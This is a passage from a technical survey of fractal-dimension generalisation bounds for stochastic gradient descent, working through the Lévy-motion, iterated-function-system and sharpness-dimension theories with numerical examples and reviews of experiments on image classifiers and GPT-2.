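The model replaces SGD with a continuous-time process in which the weights drift against the gradient of the training loss while two kinds of noise perturb them. One is Brownian motion, which is Gaussian and continuous, and the other is a Lévy motion, which can jump. The Lévy motion has a tail index $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, and is Brownian when $\alpha = 2$. When $\alpha < 2$, the probability of a jump longer than $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$, and the variance is infinite.

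In time $t$, such a motion typically travels a distance of order $t^{1/\alpha}$. It therefore takes time of about $\varepsilon^\alpha$ to leave a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, so about $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$ balls are needed to cover a path that lasts one unit of time. The dimension of the path is therefore $\alpha$ whenever the model has at least two weights. Since $\alpha$ is at most 2, the dimension cannot exceed 2 even with 20 million weights. Heavier tails give a smaller dimension, because the path then consists of tight clusters with long jumps between them.

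The bound follows from the usual covering argument with $\varepsilon=1/(L\sqrt n)$. The term $2L\varepsilon$ is then $2/\sqrt n$, and $\log N(\varepsilon)$ is about $\tfrac12d_H\log(nL^2)$ if $d_H$ is the path's dimension. With some slack in the constants, a loss between 0 and $B$ satisfies

$$\text{gap}\le B\sqrt{\frac{2d_H\log(nL^2)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

at every point of the path, provided that $n$ is sufficiently large.

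For $n=50{,}000$, $L=B=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and the largest possible dimension, 2, the bound is 0.030. The image classifier of Zhang and colleagues had a generalisation gap of 0.14 even when trained on true labels. With a smoothed version of the error rate as the loss, $L$ would have to be about $10^{50}$ to raise the bound to 0.14. So this network must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

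### What the dimension leaves out

The step size disappears when $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. A path of overall size $r$ needs about $(r/\varepsilon)^\alpha$ balls, whose logarithm is $\alpha\log r+\alpha\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Dividing by $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and taking the limit removes $r$. But one would expect the settings to affect $r$ first, because $\eta$ multiplies every movement of the weights and a larger $b$ reduces the noise. With $n=50{,}000$, $L=1$ and $r=10$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is 5.4 and $\log r$ is 2.3, so $r$ is not negligible in practice. The theorem avoids the problem by requiring a sufficiently large $n$, but Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is unknown in advance.

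The settings can also change $\alpha$, but the 2020 theory takes $\alpha$ as given. Camuto and colleagues later gave a formula for the dimension. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and Şimşekli (2026) derived a "sharpness dimension" from the full spectrum of the Hessian.

Another difficulty is that a real run visits only finitely many points. This set has dimension 0, or 1 if straight lines join the points. Neither value depends on $\eta$, so the fractal is a property of the continuous model and not of the run itself.

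The assumptions hide the influence of the data. The theorem above assumes that only countably many different examples exist, and it covers the union of the paths from all possible training sets. A countable union never has a higher Hausdorff dimension than its largest member, but it can have a higher box-counting dimension. For example, a single point has box-counting dimension 0, but the set of rational numbers, a countable union of points, has box-counting dimension 1. The regularity assumption rules out such an increase, so the paths from different training sets cannot together fill up the space.

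A second theorem uses the dimension $d_S$ of the single path that comes from the actual sample $S$. Here the union bound runs over centres that the path visits, and the data influence which centres those are. Şimşekli and colleagues therefore introduce a coupling constant $M\ge1$ such that

$$\mathbb P(A\cap B')\le M\,\mathbb P(A)\,\mathbb P(B')$$

for every event $A$ about the empirical risks and every event $B'$ about which regions the path visits. If $M=1$, the two are independent. The bound becomes

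$$\text{gap}\le2B\sqrt{\frac{(d_S+1)\log^2(nL^2)+\log(7M/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With the same numbers and $M=1$, the bound rises from 0.10 at dimension 0 to 0.17 at dimension 2, so the dimension can change it by a factor of at most 1.7. $M$ can increase it far more. Suppose the labels are $n$ coin flips and all of them can be recovered from the path. Each sequence of labels has probability $2^{-n}$, as does the path that corresponds to it, so $M$ is at least $2^n$. The bound is then at least $2B\sqrt{\log2}\approx1.67B$, which exceeds the range of the loss. Şimşekli and colleagues concede that the condition on $M$ is hard to verify in practice.

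The original conference version of the paper had a mistake in the statement and proof of this second theorem. The mistake was later corrected, as was an imprecision that Nagarajan had pointed out in a definition.

### The VGG experiments

Şimşekli and colleagues tested the theory on VGG networks, a family of image classifiers, with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 to 20 million weights. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the data, with seven step sizes from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ and batch sizes from 32 to 256. From the last pass they estimated a tail index for each layer and took the largest as an upper limit on the dimension.

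The gap between training and test accuracy increased with this estimate. The 4-layer network had the fewest weights but a much higher estimated dimension and a larger gap than the deeper networks, which a count of weights would not predict. The ratio $\eta/b$, a simpler predictor, correlated with the gap only in the 16- and 19-layer networks. Some estimates exceeded 2, the theoretical maximum, and the paper attributes this to the estimator. The ranking of the networks may still be informative, but the estimates are not reliable enough to put into the formula.

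They also ran a simulation in which $M$ is exactly 1. In place of a training algorithm, they used a Lévy motion in 10 dimensions that ignored the training data, with the loss from a logistic regression problem. The largest gap along the path shrank as the tails became heavier, for every sample size tested. This supports the theory when the path doesn't depend on the data, but a useful training algorithm has to depend on its data.

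### Measuring the path directly

*Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, 2021) drops the heavy-tailed model and uses the persistent-homology dimension, which equals the box-counting dimension for bounded sets and is easier to estimate. If a ball grows around each point of the path until all the balls have merged into one cluster, the distances at which clusters merge are the edge lengths of the shortest tree that connects all the points. Let $E$ be the total length of this tree.

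If $k$ points fill a set of dimension $D$, neighbouring points are about $k^{-1/D}$ apart, so $E$ grows as $k\cdot k^{-1/D}=k^{1-1/D}$. Birdal and colleagues compute $E$ for random subsets of the path, plot $\log E$ against $\log k$, and use the slope $m$ to estimate $D=1/(1-m)$. On simulated Lévy motions in 128 dimensions, the method slightly overestimated the known dimension.

For AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, they compared the dimension with the gap using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if two quantities always rank a pair of runs in the same order and −1 if they always rank it in opposite orders. The coefficient was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at batch sizes of 64, 100 and 128. They also added the dimension to the training loss as a penalty, which raised the test accuracy of a small network on CIFAR-10, mostly at learning rates where it had been doing badly. Their bound still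 contains $M$.

Euclidean distance between weights is a poor guide to how differently two networks behave. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli, 2023) instead uses the average change in loss over the training examples as the distance, which removes the need for a Lipschitz constant. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) then proves a version that shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. Both bounds still contain the coupling term, as a mutual information between the data and the path.

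### Does the dimension predict the gap?

In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments of Dupuis and colleagues on a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes. They suspected that the learning rate affected both the dimension and the gap, which would make the two correlate even if neither influenced the other.

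On MNIST, the loss-based dimension of a 7-layer network had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the generalisation gap, while the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which needs no measurement, had a correlation of −0.98. On a regression task with California house prices, the dimension did better than the ratio. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the loss-based dimension had a correlation of −0.31, which is the wrong sign, because several runs at high learning rates had a large dimension and a small gap.

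Tan and colleagues then fixed the batch size, removed the effect of the learning rate from both the dimension and the generalisation gap, and correlated what was left. Most of the correlation disappeared for the Euclidean dimension, particularly at larger batch sizes. The loss-based dimension kept a significant correlation more often, but its sign was not always the one the theory suggests. For a 7-layer network on the housing data at a batch size of 200, the correlation was −0.82, meaning that runs with a larger dimension tended to have a smaller gap.

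A conditional independence test covered 24 combinations of network, distance and batch size on each dataset. Given the learning rate, it found no significant dependence between fractal dimension and generalisation gap in 20 of the 24 combinations on MNIST, but found dependence in 20 of the 24 on the housing data.

Tan and colleagues also ran two experiments that varied something other than the learning rate and batch size. In one, they trained networks on random labels before training them on the true ones, which leaves a larger generalisation gap than usual. Compared with normally trained networks, these had a higher dimension with AlexNet, as expected, but a lower one with a 5-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the other, they varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, and neither dimension rose and fell with the gap.

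These results undermine the use of the dimension as a predictor of the generalisation gap, but they do not refute the theorems, since an upper bound can hold without rising and falling with the gap. Tan and colleagues suggest that practical training may violate the technical assumptions, or that the mutual information may dominate the bound, but they found no pattern that explains when the dimension fails. They tested a narrow grid of settings and used only plain SGD without weight decay.

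### Bounds for finite paths

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, tackled the problem that any real path has dimension 0. They kept the tree length $E$, which is meaningful for finitely many points, and dropped the limit. With Euclidean distance, their bound is

$$\text{gap}\le2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+4L\sqrt n\,E/B)}{n}}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

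for every $n$, where $I$ is the total mutual information. This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any joint event about the data and the path is more probable than it would be if they were independent.

The step size can enter this bound explicitly. The shortest tree is no longer than the path, and each step of SGD has length at most $\eta L$, so $E\le\eta LT$. With $L=B=1$, $\eta=0.1$, $T=1{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$, the first two terms total 0.052. Doubling $\eta$ raises the total only to 0.053, because $E$ is inside a logarithm, and a path a thousand times longer would give 0.063. For the bound to hold for a network that fits random labels with a gap of 0.90, nearly all of the bound must come from $I$, which Andreeva and colleagues cannot compute.

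A second version uses magnitude, which *Metric Space Magnitude and Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Andreeva, Limbeck and colleagues, 2023) had proposed as a predictor of generalisation. Magnitude is an effective number of points. For two points at distance $x$ it is $2/(1+e^{-x})$, which is close to 1 if they nearly coincide and close to 2 if they are far apart. The bound uses a variant that discards negative contributions.

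In the experiments, $E$ tracked the gap better than the dimension did. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using the loss-based distance, Kendall's coefficient between $E$ and the gap was 0.95 when only the learning rate varied and 0.67 when only the batch size varied. For the persistent-homology dimension, the values were 0.93 and −0.67, so the dimension ranked batch sizes in the wrong order. The new measures also correlated strongly with the gap in graph networks and, according to *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), in diffusion models.

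This only partly answers Tan and colleagues' objection. If the learning rate changed both quantities separately, one would still expect a coefficient of 0.95 when only the learning rate varies. Ruling that out requires comparing runs with the same settings, as Tan and colleagues did for the older measures.

### Stability in place of mutual information

Tuci and colleagues replace the mutual information with a stability parameter $\kappa$, defined by comparing two training runs that use the same random choices but differ in $J$ training examples. For a point chosen on the first run's path, the second path must contain a point whose loss on any example differs by at most $\kappa J$, on average over the random choices. They call this condition random set stability.

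Their main inequality limits the expected worst gap along the path to $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_J+2J\kappa$, where $\mathrm{Rad}_J$ is the Rademacher complexity of the path on $J$ fresh examples. For a path of $T$ points and a loss between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{Rad}_J$ is at most $\sqrt{2\log T/J}$. A larger $J$ reduces this complexity term but increases the stability term $2J\kappa$. Setting $J=\kappa^{-2/3}$ makes both terms of order $\kappa^{1/3}$, apart from the logarithm. If $\kappa$ falls as $1/n$, the bound falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so a thousand times more data reduces it by a factor of 10. The usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate would reduce it by a factor of about 32.

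Leroux and colleagues consider this the only known approach when the mutual information is intractable. However, the bounds hold only on average over training sets and do not cover the loss-based distance.

To estimate $\kappa$, Tuci and colleagues replaced 50 training examples, retrained, and measured the largest change in loss on 500 held-out examples. This underestimates $\kappa$, which should account for every possible example. For a vision transformer and a graph network, the resulting bounds on the error gap were between 48 and 105 per cent, while the actual worst gaps were between 4.6 and 12.8 per cent. A tenfold increase in the learning rate raised both the bound and the gap in every comparison. Increasing the batch size from 64 to 128 raised the bound slightly in all four comparisons, but the gap rose in two and fell in two.

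An explicit formula for $\kappa$ gives much weaker results than these measurements. For SGD with step sizes $c/k$ and weights confined to a ball of radius $r$,

$$\kappa=\frac{4Lr}{n-1}\left(\frac{L}{Gr}\right)^{1/(Gc+1)}\sum_{k=1}^{T}k^{Gc/(Gc+1)}.$$

With $L=G=r=1$, $c=0.5$, $T=1{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$, this is 0.60, more than a thousand times the largest measured value. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound in terms of $E$ is at least $4\kappa^{1/3}$, which is 3.4 here. Bringing even this minimum below 1 would take nearly 2 million training examples.

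## Writing the dimension in terms of step size, batch size and curvature

The 2020 path bound doesn't include the step size, partly because Şimşekli and colleagues replaced SGD with a continuous-time process. Camuto and colleagues kept SGD's discrete steps, because a continuous process typically approximates SGD well only when the step size is unrealistically small. In their analysis, the dimension depends on how many different steps SGD can take and how strongly each one contracts.

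### SGD as a random choice among maps

Divide the training set once into $n/b$ batches, and let $\hat F_i$ be the average loss on batch $i$. A step on this batch moves the weights from $w$ to

$$h_i(w)=w-\eta\nabla\hat F_i(w).$$

At each step SGD picks one of these $n/b$ maps at random and applies it. Such a set of maps, with a probability for each, is an iterated function system.

Two runs that start in different places but receive the same batches merge if every map brings points closer together, which is the contraction that Park and colleagues used. They also merge if the maps contract only on average, meaning that $\sum_i p_i\log c_i<0$, where $c_i$ is the largest factor by which $h_i$ can stretch a distance and $p_i$ is the probability of $h_i$. The condition uses logarithms because the factors of successive steps multiply. In *Dimension estimates for invariant measures of contracting-on-average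 iterated function systems*, Rams gives an example in which one map shrinks distances by a factor of 20 and the other expands them by a factor of 5. If the first map comes up three times out of four, the average logarithm is −1.84. Over many steps, distances then shrink by a factor of about 6 per step, although a quarter of the steps expand them.

Under this condition, the distribution of the weights converges to the same stationary distribution from any starting point, and a further step leaves that distribution unchanged. SGD with a constant step size keeps moving the weights within this distribution. Camuto and colleagues bound the gap using the distribution's dimension, which is the smallest Hausdorff dimension of any set that contains the weights with probability 1.

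### Two examples and a Cantor set

Their simplest illustration has one weight, a batch size of 1 and two training examples, with losses $w^2/2$ and $w^2/2-w$. The two maps are

$$h_1(w)=(1-\eta)w,\qquad h_2(w)=(1-\eta)w+\eta.$$

With $\eta=2/3$, the first map squeezes the interval from 0 to 1 into its left third and the second into its right third. After $k$ steps the weight must lie in one of $2^k$ intervals of length $3^{-k}$, so the stationary distribution is supported on the Cantor set, whose dimension is 0.63. The fractal comes from the random choice between two examples and doesn't require heavy-tailed noise.

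The same count works for other step sizes. Each of the $2^k$ sequences of $k$ batches leaves an interval of length $(1-\eta)^k$, so the dimension is at most $\log2/\log(1/(1-\eta))$. At $\eta=1/2$ this bound equals 1, and the two half-intervals fit together exactly. At $\eta=1/3$ it is 1.71, which is useless because a set on a line has dimension at most 1. The bound is too large because the images of the two maps, from 0 to 2/3 and from 1/3 to 1, overlap, and the count treats overlapping pieces as separate. At $\eta=1/100$, another value that Camuto and colleagues simulated, the bound is 69.

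Rams proved the general version, in which the dimension is at most the entropy of the random choice divided by the average rate of contraction. The dimension equals this ratio if the maps scale all directions equally and send some open region into non-overlapping parts of itself. Any smooth map of a line with a non-zero slope meets the first condition, but at $\eta=1/3$ the overlap violates the second.

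A smaller dimension does not necessarily mean a better model, because the empirical risk can rise as the dimension falls. The average loss of the two examples is lowest at $w=1/2$, and under the stationary distribution its expected value exceeds that minimum by $\eta/(8(2-\eta))$. The excess is 0.0006 at $\eta=1/100$ and 0.0625 at $\eta=2/3$. At $\eta=1$ the weight keeps jumping between 0 and 1, so the dimension is 0, but the excess is 0.125. The theory concerns only the generalisation gap, so the empirical risk must be determined separately.

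### The general bound

For a smooth loss, $h_i$ stretches small distances near $w$ by at most $\|I-\eta\nabla^2\hat F_i(w)\|$, the largest absolute eigenvalue of that matrix. Let $\Lambda$ be the average contraction rate,

$$\Lambda=\mathbb E_{i,W}\left[\log\frac{1}{\|I-\eta\nabla^2\hat F_i(W)\|}\right],$$

where $i$ is a random batch and $W$ comes from the stationary distribution. If all batches are equally likely, the entropy is $\log(n/b)$. Rams's theorem then limits the dimension to $\log(n/b)/\Lambda$, and the result of Camuto and colleagues becomes

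$$|\text{gap}|\le8\nu\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/b)}{\Lambda}\cdot\frac{\log^2(nL^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(13M/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, for sufficiently large $n$. Here $\nu$ measures how widely the loss varies between examples. For a loss that varies over a range $B$, it is at most $B/2$. $M$ is the coupling constant from the 2020 theory, now applied to the stationary distribution.

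One of the two logarithms in $\log^2(nL^2)$ comes from counting the balls in a cover of radius about $1/(L\sqrt n)$. The other allows for not knowing how quickly the number of balls approaches the growth rate that the dimension describes. This allowance is sufficient only for large $n$, and the theorem gives no threshold.

The bound now includes all the missing quantities. The step size $\eta$ multiplies the Hessian in $\Lambda$, the batch size affects both the number of maps and each batch's Hessian, and the data determine the Hessians and the stationary distribution. The bound is still not explicit, because computing $\Lambda$ requires an average over the stationary distribution, for which there is generally no known formula. One has to train the network and average over the final part of the run, so the bound can be computed only after training.

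### Least squares

The difficulty disappears if the Hessian is the same for all weights, as in the least-squares problem with weight decay. The Hessian of a batch is then $\lambda I+A_i$, where $A_i$ is the average of $a_ja_j^\top$ over the batch and has eigenvalues between 0 and $R^2$. The eigenvalues of $I-\eta(\lambda I+A_i)$ lie between $1-\eta\lambda-\eta R^2$ and $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta<1/(R^2+\lambda)$, all of them are positive and the norm is at most $1-\eta\lambda$. Therefore

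$$\dim\le\frac{\log(n/b)}{\log\big(1/(1-\eta\lambda)\big)}.$$

This formula can be evaluated before training. In the example problem, with $n=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.1$, it gives the following values. The last column uses $L=M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Step size $\eta$ | Batch size $b$ | Limit on the dimension | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 458 | $15.8\nu$ |
| 0.5 | 100 | 90 | $7.0\nu$ |
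| 0.9 | 100 | 49 | $5.2\nu$ |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 45 | $4.9\nu$ |

When $\eta\lambda$ is small, the limit on the dimension is close to $\log(n/b)/(\eta\lambda)$, so the limit on the gap is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Step size and weight decay therefore affect both limits only through their product. Halving $\lambda$ has nearly the same effect as halving $\eta$, and raises the limit on the dimension from 90 to 182.

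The inputs affect only the condition on $\eta$, because the formula uses the direction that contracts most slowly. A batch of 100 examples can curve the loss in at most 100 directions. In a model with more weights than that, weight decay alone contracts the remaining directions, by a factor of exactly $1-\eta\lambda$. The dimension never exceeds the number of weights, so the formula is of no use for a model with few weights. In the 20-weight version of the problem, it gives a limit of 90, although the dimension is at most 20.

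All four rows give vacuous bounds on the generalisation gap for ordinary losses. With $\nu=B/2$, a bound of $7\nu$ is 3.5 times $B$, the range of the loss. The worst-case $L$ of 12 raises the bound to about $11\nu$. Removing the second logarithm would lower the $7\nu$ to $2.3\nu$, which is still above $B$. As data is added, the bound falls below $B$ at about 220,000 examples if the number of batches stays at 100, and at about 450,000 if the batch size stays at 100. Camuto and colleagues therefore suggest increasing the batch size in proportion to $n$, so that $n/b$ stays constant.

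Larger steps also stop helping beyond a certain point. The proof covers steps above $1/(R^2+\lambda)$, where the largest curvature can make the eigenvalues negative and the norm is at most the larger of $1-\eta\lambda$ and $\eta(R^2+\lambda)-1$. In the example problem, these two values are equal at $\eta=1.67$, where the limit on the dimension is lowest, at 25. The limit rises to 59 at $\eta=1.75$ and goes to infinity as $\eta$ approaches $2/(R^2+\lambda)$, about 1.82.

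### Other models and optimisers

Camuto and colleagues derived similar formulas for several other problems. For support vector machines with a smoothed loss, the limit on the dimension is the same as for least squares, but the condition on $\eta$ is different. For logistic regression, they replace $1-\eta\lambda$ with $1-\eta\lambda+\eta R^2/4$, provided that $R<2\sqrt\lambda$. With $R=0.5$ and the other settings of the example problem, this gives a limit of 243, which is looser than necessary. The logistic loss is convex, so its curvature can only help the weights contract. For $\eta<1/(\lambda+R^2/4)$, the least-squares argument therefore still gives $1-\eta\lambda$ and a limit of 90.

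Neural networks are much harder to analyse. The paper treats a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and fixed output weights. The factor is $1-\eta(\lambda-C)$, where $C$ depends on the largest training error, the output weights and the length of the inputs. The result requires $\lambda>C$, so weight decay must be strong enough to outweigh any downward curvature of the loss. With $\lambda=0.1$, $C=0.09$ and $\eta=0.5$, the limit on the dimension is 919. The largest training error depends on the weights, so evaluating the formula before training requires a bound on that error.

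A stochastic Newton method multiplies each batch gradient by the inverse of that batch's Hessian. In least squares this contracts every direction by a factor of $1-\eta$, so $\lambda$ and $R$ disappear from the formula. With 100 batches and $\eta=0.5$, the bound on the dimension falls from 90 to 6.6, and the bound on the gap falls to $1.9\nu$, just below the range of the loss. But each Newton step moves the weights halfway to the solution for a single batch of 100 examples, so the small gap may come with a high training loss, as in the two-example problem.

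### What the formula still hides

The upper limit on the dimension falls to zero at $b=n$, but $M$, the main hidden quantity, can become arbitrarily large as $b$ approaches $n$. The generalisation bound depends on $M$ only through its logarithm, so $M$ has to be enormous to matter. In the earlier example of coin-flip labels that can be read from the weights, 10,000 labels would make this logarithm at least 6,931. That adds as much to the bound as 82 extra dimensions, whereas moving from $b=100$ to $b=1{,}000$ lowers the limit on the dimension by only 45.

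The effect of batch size also depends on how SGD chooses its batches. The formula assumes that the data are divided once into $n/b$ fixed batches. If SGD instead draws any $b$ of the $n$ examples at each step, the number of maps is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{b}$. (One line of the published proof uses this count before switching to $n/b$.) In the example problem, the limit on the dimension is then about 10,900 for $b=100$ and 63,300 for $b=1{,}000$, so a larger batch makes the bound worse. This trend reverses only above $b=n/2$. Engineers often reshuffle the data before each pass, which matches neither scheme exactly.

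The number of steps $T$ does not appear, because the stationary distribution describes the weights after infinitely many steps. Camuto and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. It matters little for the example problem, where each step at $\eta=0.5$ multiplies the influence of the starting point by at most 0.95, so 135 steps reduce it by a factor of at least 1,000. A neural network may have no such rate.

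### Tests on neural networks

Camuto and colleagues tested the general formula on fully connected networks and on the VGG11 and VGG16 image classifiers. They used the image datasets CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and the Boston house-price data. Batch sizes were 50 or 100, and for most networks they tried 26 step sizes between 0.0075 and 0.26. They trained the classifiers until every training example was classified correctly, then continued for 200 steps and saved the weights after each step. For each set of saved weights, they estimated the norm of $I-\eta\nabla^2\hat F_i(w)$ for 50 batches. This matrix is too large to store for a network with 20 million weights, so they estimated its norm by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by it, which needs only products of the Hessian with a vector.

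Their measure of complexity is the inverse of the average logarithm of these norms. It correlated positively with the gap for every type of network, with a p-value below 0.001. On the house-price data, it fell as $\eta$ rose, as the theory predicts. For classifiers with cross-entropy loss, it showed no clear trend with $\eta$.

The correlation may come from the training settings alone. The runs differed in $\eta$ and $b$, and Tan and colleagues found for the path dimension that pooling such runs can produce a correlation in this way. The theorem may also not apply, because the norm is below 1 only if every eigenvalue of the batch Hessian lies strictly between 0 and $2/\eta$. The training settings in the paper do not mention weight decay. Without it, a network with 20 million weights almost certainly has directions in which the loss on 100 examples is flat or curves downwards. The norm is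 then at least 1 and the maps do not contract, so the theorem would not explain the correlation even if it is real.

### When the steps are too large to contract

Contraction also fails where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. Neural networks often train close to this limit, at the edge of stability. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) simulated SGD from saved checkpoints with a range of step sizes and the same sequence of batches. For most mid-training checkpoints, runs with smaller step sizes than the one in use stayed bounded, and runs with larger ones exploded.

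For the stability of SGD, the curvature of individual batches matters more than the sharpness of the full training loss. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) measures batch sharpness, the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. SGD can become unstable when batch sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$, even if the sharpness of the full loss is below that limit. In experiments, instability set in at this threshold. Checking the full Hessian is therefore not enough to show that the maps of Camuto and colleagues contract.

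In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci and colleagues drop the requirement that the training steps contract. They fix an infinite sequence of past batches, start the weights from every point in a bounded region far in the past, and apply the batches up to the present. The weights end up in a set called the random attractor. If the steps contract, all starting points merge and the attractor is a single point. If some directions expand while others contract, the steps stretch and fold the region into a set that can be fractal, provided the weights stay bounded.

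### The sharpness dimension

Let $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ be the singular values of $I-\eta\nabla^2\hat F_i(w)$, which are the absolute values $|1-\eta\alpha|$ for the eigenvalues $\alpha$ of the batch Hessian. For each $k$, take the largest value of $\log\sigma_k$ anywhere on the attractor and average it over the random batches. Call the result $\rho_k$. It is positive if the $k$-th direction expands and negative if it contracts. Let $j$ be the largest number for which $\rho_1+\dots+\rho_j\ge0$. The sharpness dimension is

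$$\dim_S=j+\frac{\rho_1+\dots+\rho_j}{|\rho_{j+1}|}.$$

It is 0 if $\rho_1<0$, and equals the number of weights if the sum never becomes negative.

The formula comes from another covering argument. One step turns a small ball into an ellipsoid with axes proportional to $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$. Covering the ellipsoid with balls as wide as its $(j+1)$-th axis takes about $\sigma_1\cdots\sigma_j/\sigma_{j+1}^{\,j}$ balls, because the shorter axes need no extra ones. Each step therefore increases the logarithm of the number of balls by $\rho_1+\dots+\rho_j-j\rho_{j+1}$ and decreases the logarithm of their radius by $|\rho_{j+1}|$. The ratio of the first change to the second is $\dim_S$. Each step also introduces constant factors, which Tuci and colleagues remove by treating many steps as one.

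For a model with three weights, a step size of 0.1 and Hessian eigenvalues 25, 1 and 5, the stability limit $2/\eta$ is 20, so the first direction expands. The singular values are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5, with logarithms 0.405, −0.105 and −0.693. The running sums are 0.405, 0.300 and −0.393, so $j=2$ and $\dim_S=2+0.300/0.693=2.43$. If the eigenvalues are 25, 5 and 8 instead, the logarithms are 0.405, −0.693 and −1.609. The running sum is negative at the second term, so $j=1$ and $\dim_S=1.58$. The sharpness is 25 in both cases, so the difference in dimension comes from the other eigenvalues.

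### What the new bound leaves implicit

For a loss between 0 and $B$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, the worst gap on the attractor is, with high probability, at most

$$2L\varepsilon+2B\sqrt{\frac{4\dim_S\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}}+\frac{I+\log(1/\delta)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{CB^2}{\sqrt n}$$

for every sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. With $L=B=1$, $n=10{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the dimension of 2.43 from the example, the first two terms add up to 0.15. The theorem does not say whether 0.01 is small enough, and it leaves the constant $C$ unspecified. The term $I$, the total mutual information between the attractor and the training set, is again unknown. Here it is divided by $\sqrt n$, so an $I$ of 100 is enough to add 1 to the bound.

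The coupling matters more when the dimension is small. In the least-squares problem all directions contract, so the definition gives $\dim_S=0$, whereas the formula of Camuto and colleagues gave 90. Both values are correct, because the first describes the weights for a fixed sequence of batches and the second includes the randomness of the batches. With a fixed sequence, the weights contract to a single point that depends on the data, and only $I$ can account for that dependence. The theorem excludes this case by requiring at least one $j$ for which the sum is not negative.

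A second version of the bound replaces $I$ with the stability parameter $\kappa$ from the group's 2025 paper. It limits the expected worst gap to

$$2\left[\frac Bn+L\varepsilon+\kappa^{1/3}\Big(1+B\sqrt{4\dim_S\log(1/\varepsilon)}\Big)\right].$$

Even with a favourable $\kappa=1/n$, the same numbers give 0.73.

The step size $\eta$ appears in every $\rho_k$, but substituting a new value does not show its full effect, because the Hessian also changes with $\eta$. At the edge of stability the largest eigenvalue stays near $2/\eta$, so $|1-\eta\alpha|$ stays near 1 in that direction at any step size. Any effect of $\eta$ on the dimension must then come largely from the other eigenvalues, which are unknown before training.

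In a large network much of that spectrum lies near zero, which can make $\dim_S$ large. Suppose one eigenvalue is 25 and a million others are 0.001, with $\eta=0.1$. Each nearly flat direction shrinks distances by a factor whose logarithm is only about $-0.0001$, so it takes more than 4,000 of them to offset the expanding one. The sharpness dimension is about 4,055, far below the million weights. But with $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second term of the bound is 5.5, and it falls below 1 only for dimensions below about 136.

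### Experiments with the sharpness dimension

Tuci and colleagues report correlations but no values of the bound. Their first test used a three-layer network with 12,960 weights on the MNIST digits, small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian. They trained it with plain SGD on a grid of five step sizes and five batch sizes. The sharpness dimension had the strongest correlation with the generalisation gap. The persistent-homology dimensions did not follow the gap, the tree length $E$ had only a weak positive correlation, and $\rho_1$ alone had a weak negative one. These networks used ReLU units, but the theorem requires twice-differentiable updates.

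For a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, they estimated the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues from its products with random vectors. The sharpness dimension again ranked the runs best over the whole grid, where several settings varied at once, but a persistent-homology dimension did slightly better on average when only one setting varied.

Another test concerned grokking, in which a network fits its training set early and generalises much later, often suddenly. Small networks trained on addition modulo 97, using 40 per cent of the 9,409 possible pairs, and had to predict the sums of the rest. In a two-layer network, the sharpness dimension correlated with the generalisation gap about as strongly as, or more strongly than, the tree length, the sharpness and the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). The sharpness dimension needs only the current weights, while the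 tree length needs part of the training path.

One run with a three-layer network is harder to reconcile with the theory. The sharpness dimension rose while test accuracy improved slowly, dropped sharply when accuracy jumped, and rose again after accuracy reached 100 per cent. Tuci and colleagues see this as an accurate picture of the transition, but the dimension predicted the generalisation gap correctly only during the jump. Before the jump, the dimension grew while the gap shrank, and afterwards it grew although hardly any gap remained.

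The largest test used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained from scratch on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The optimisers were SGD, SGD with momentum and AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. Across the three, the estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the generalisation gap. Under AdamW, ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap, so runs that ended in sharper regions tended to have smaller gaps.

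The AdamW result has the weakest theoretical basis. The estimates use $|1-\eta\alpha|$, where $\alpha$ is an eigenvalue of the plain Hessian. This factor describes a gradient descent step and ignores AdamW's rescaling. Tuci and colleagues leave the extension to adaptive optimisers to future work. For all three optimisers, they computed the spectrum at the trained weights, whereas the theorem takes the largest value over the whole attractor.

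## Algorithmic stability: counting the effect of one changed example

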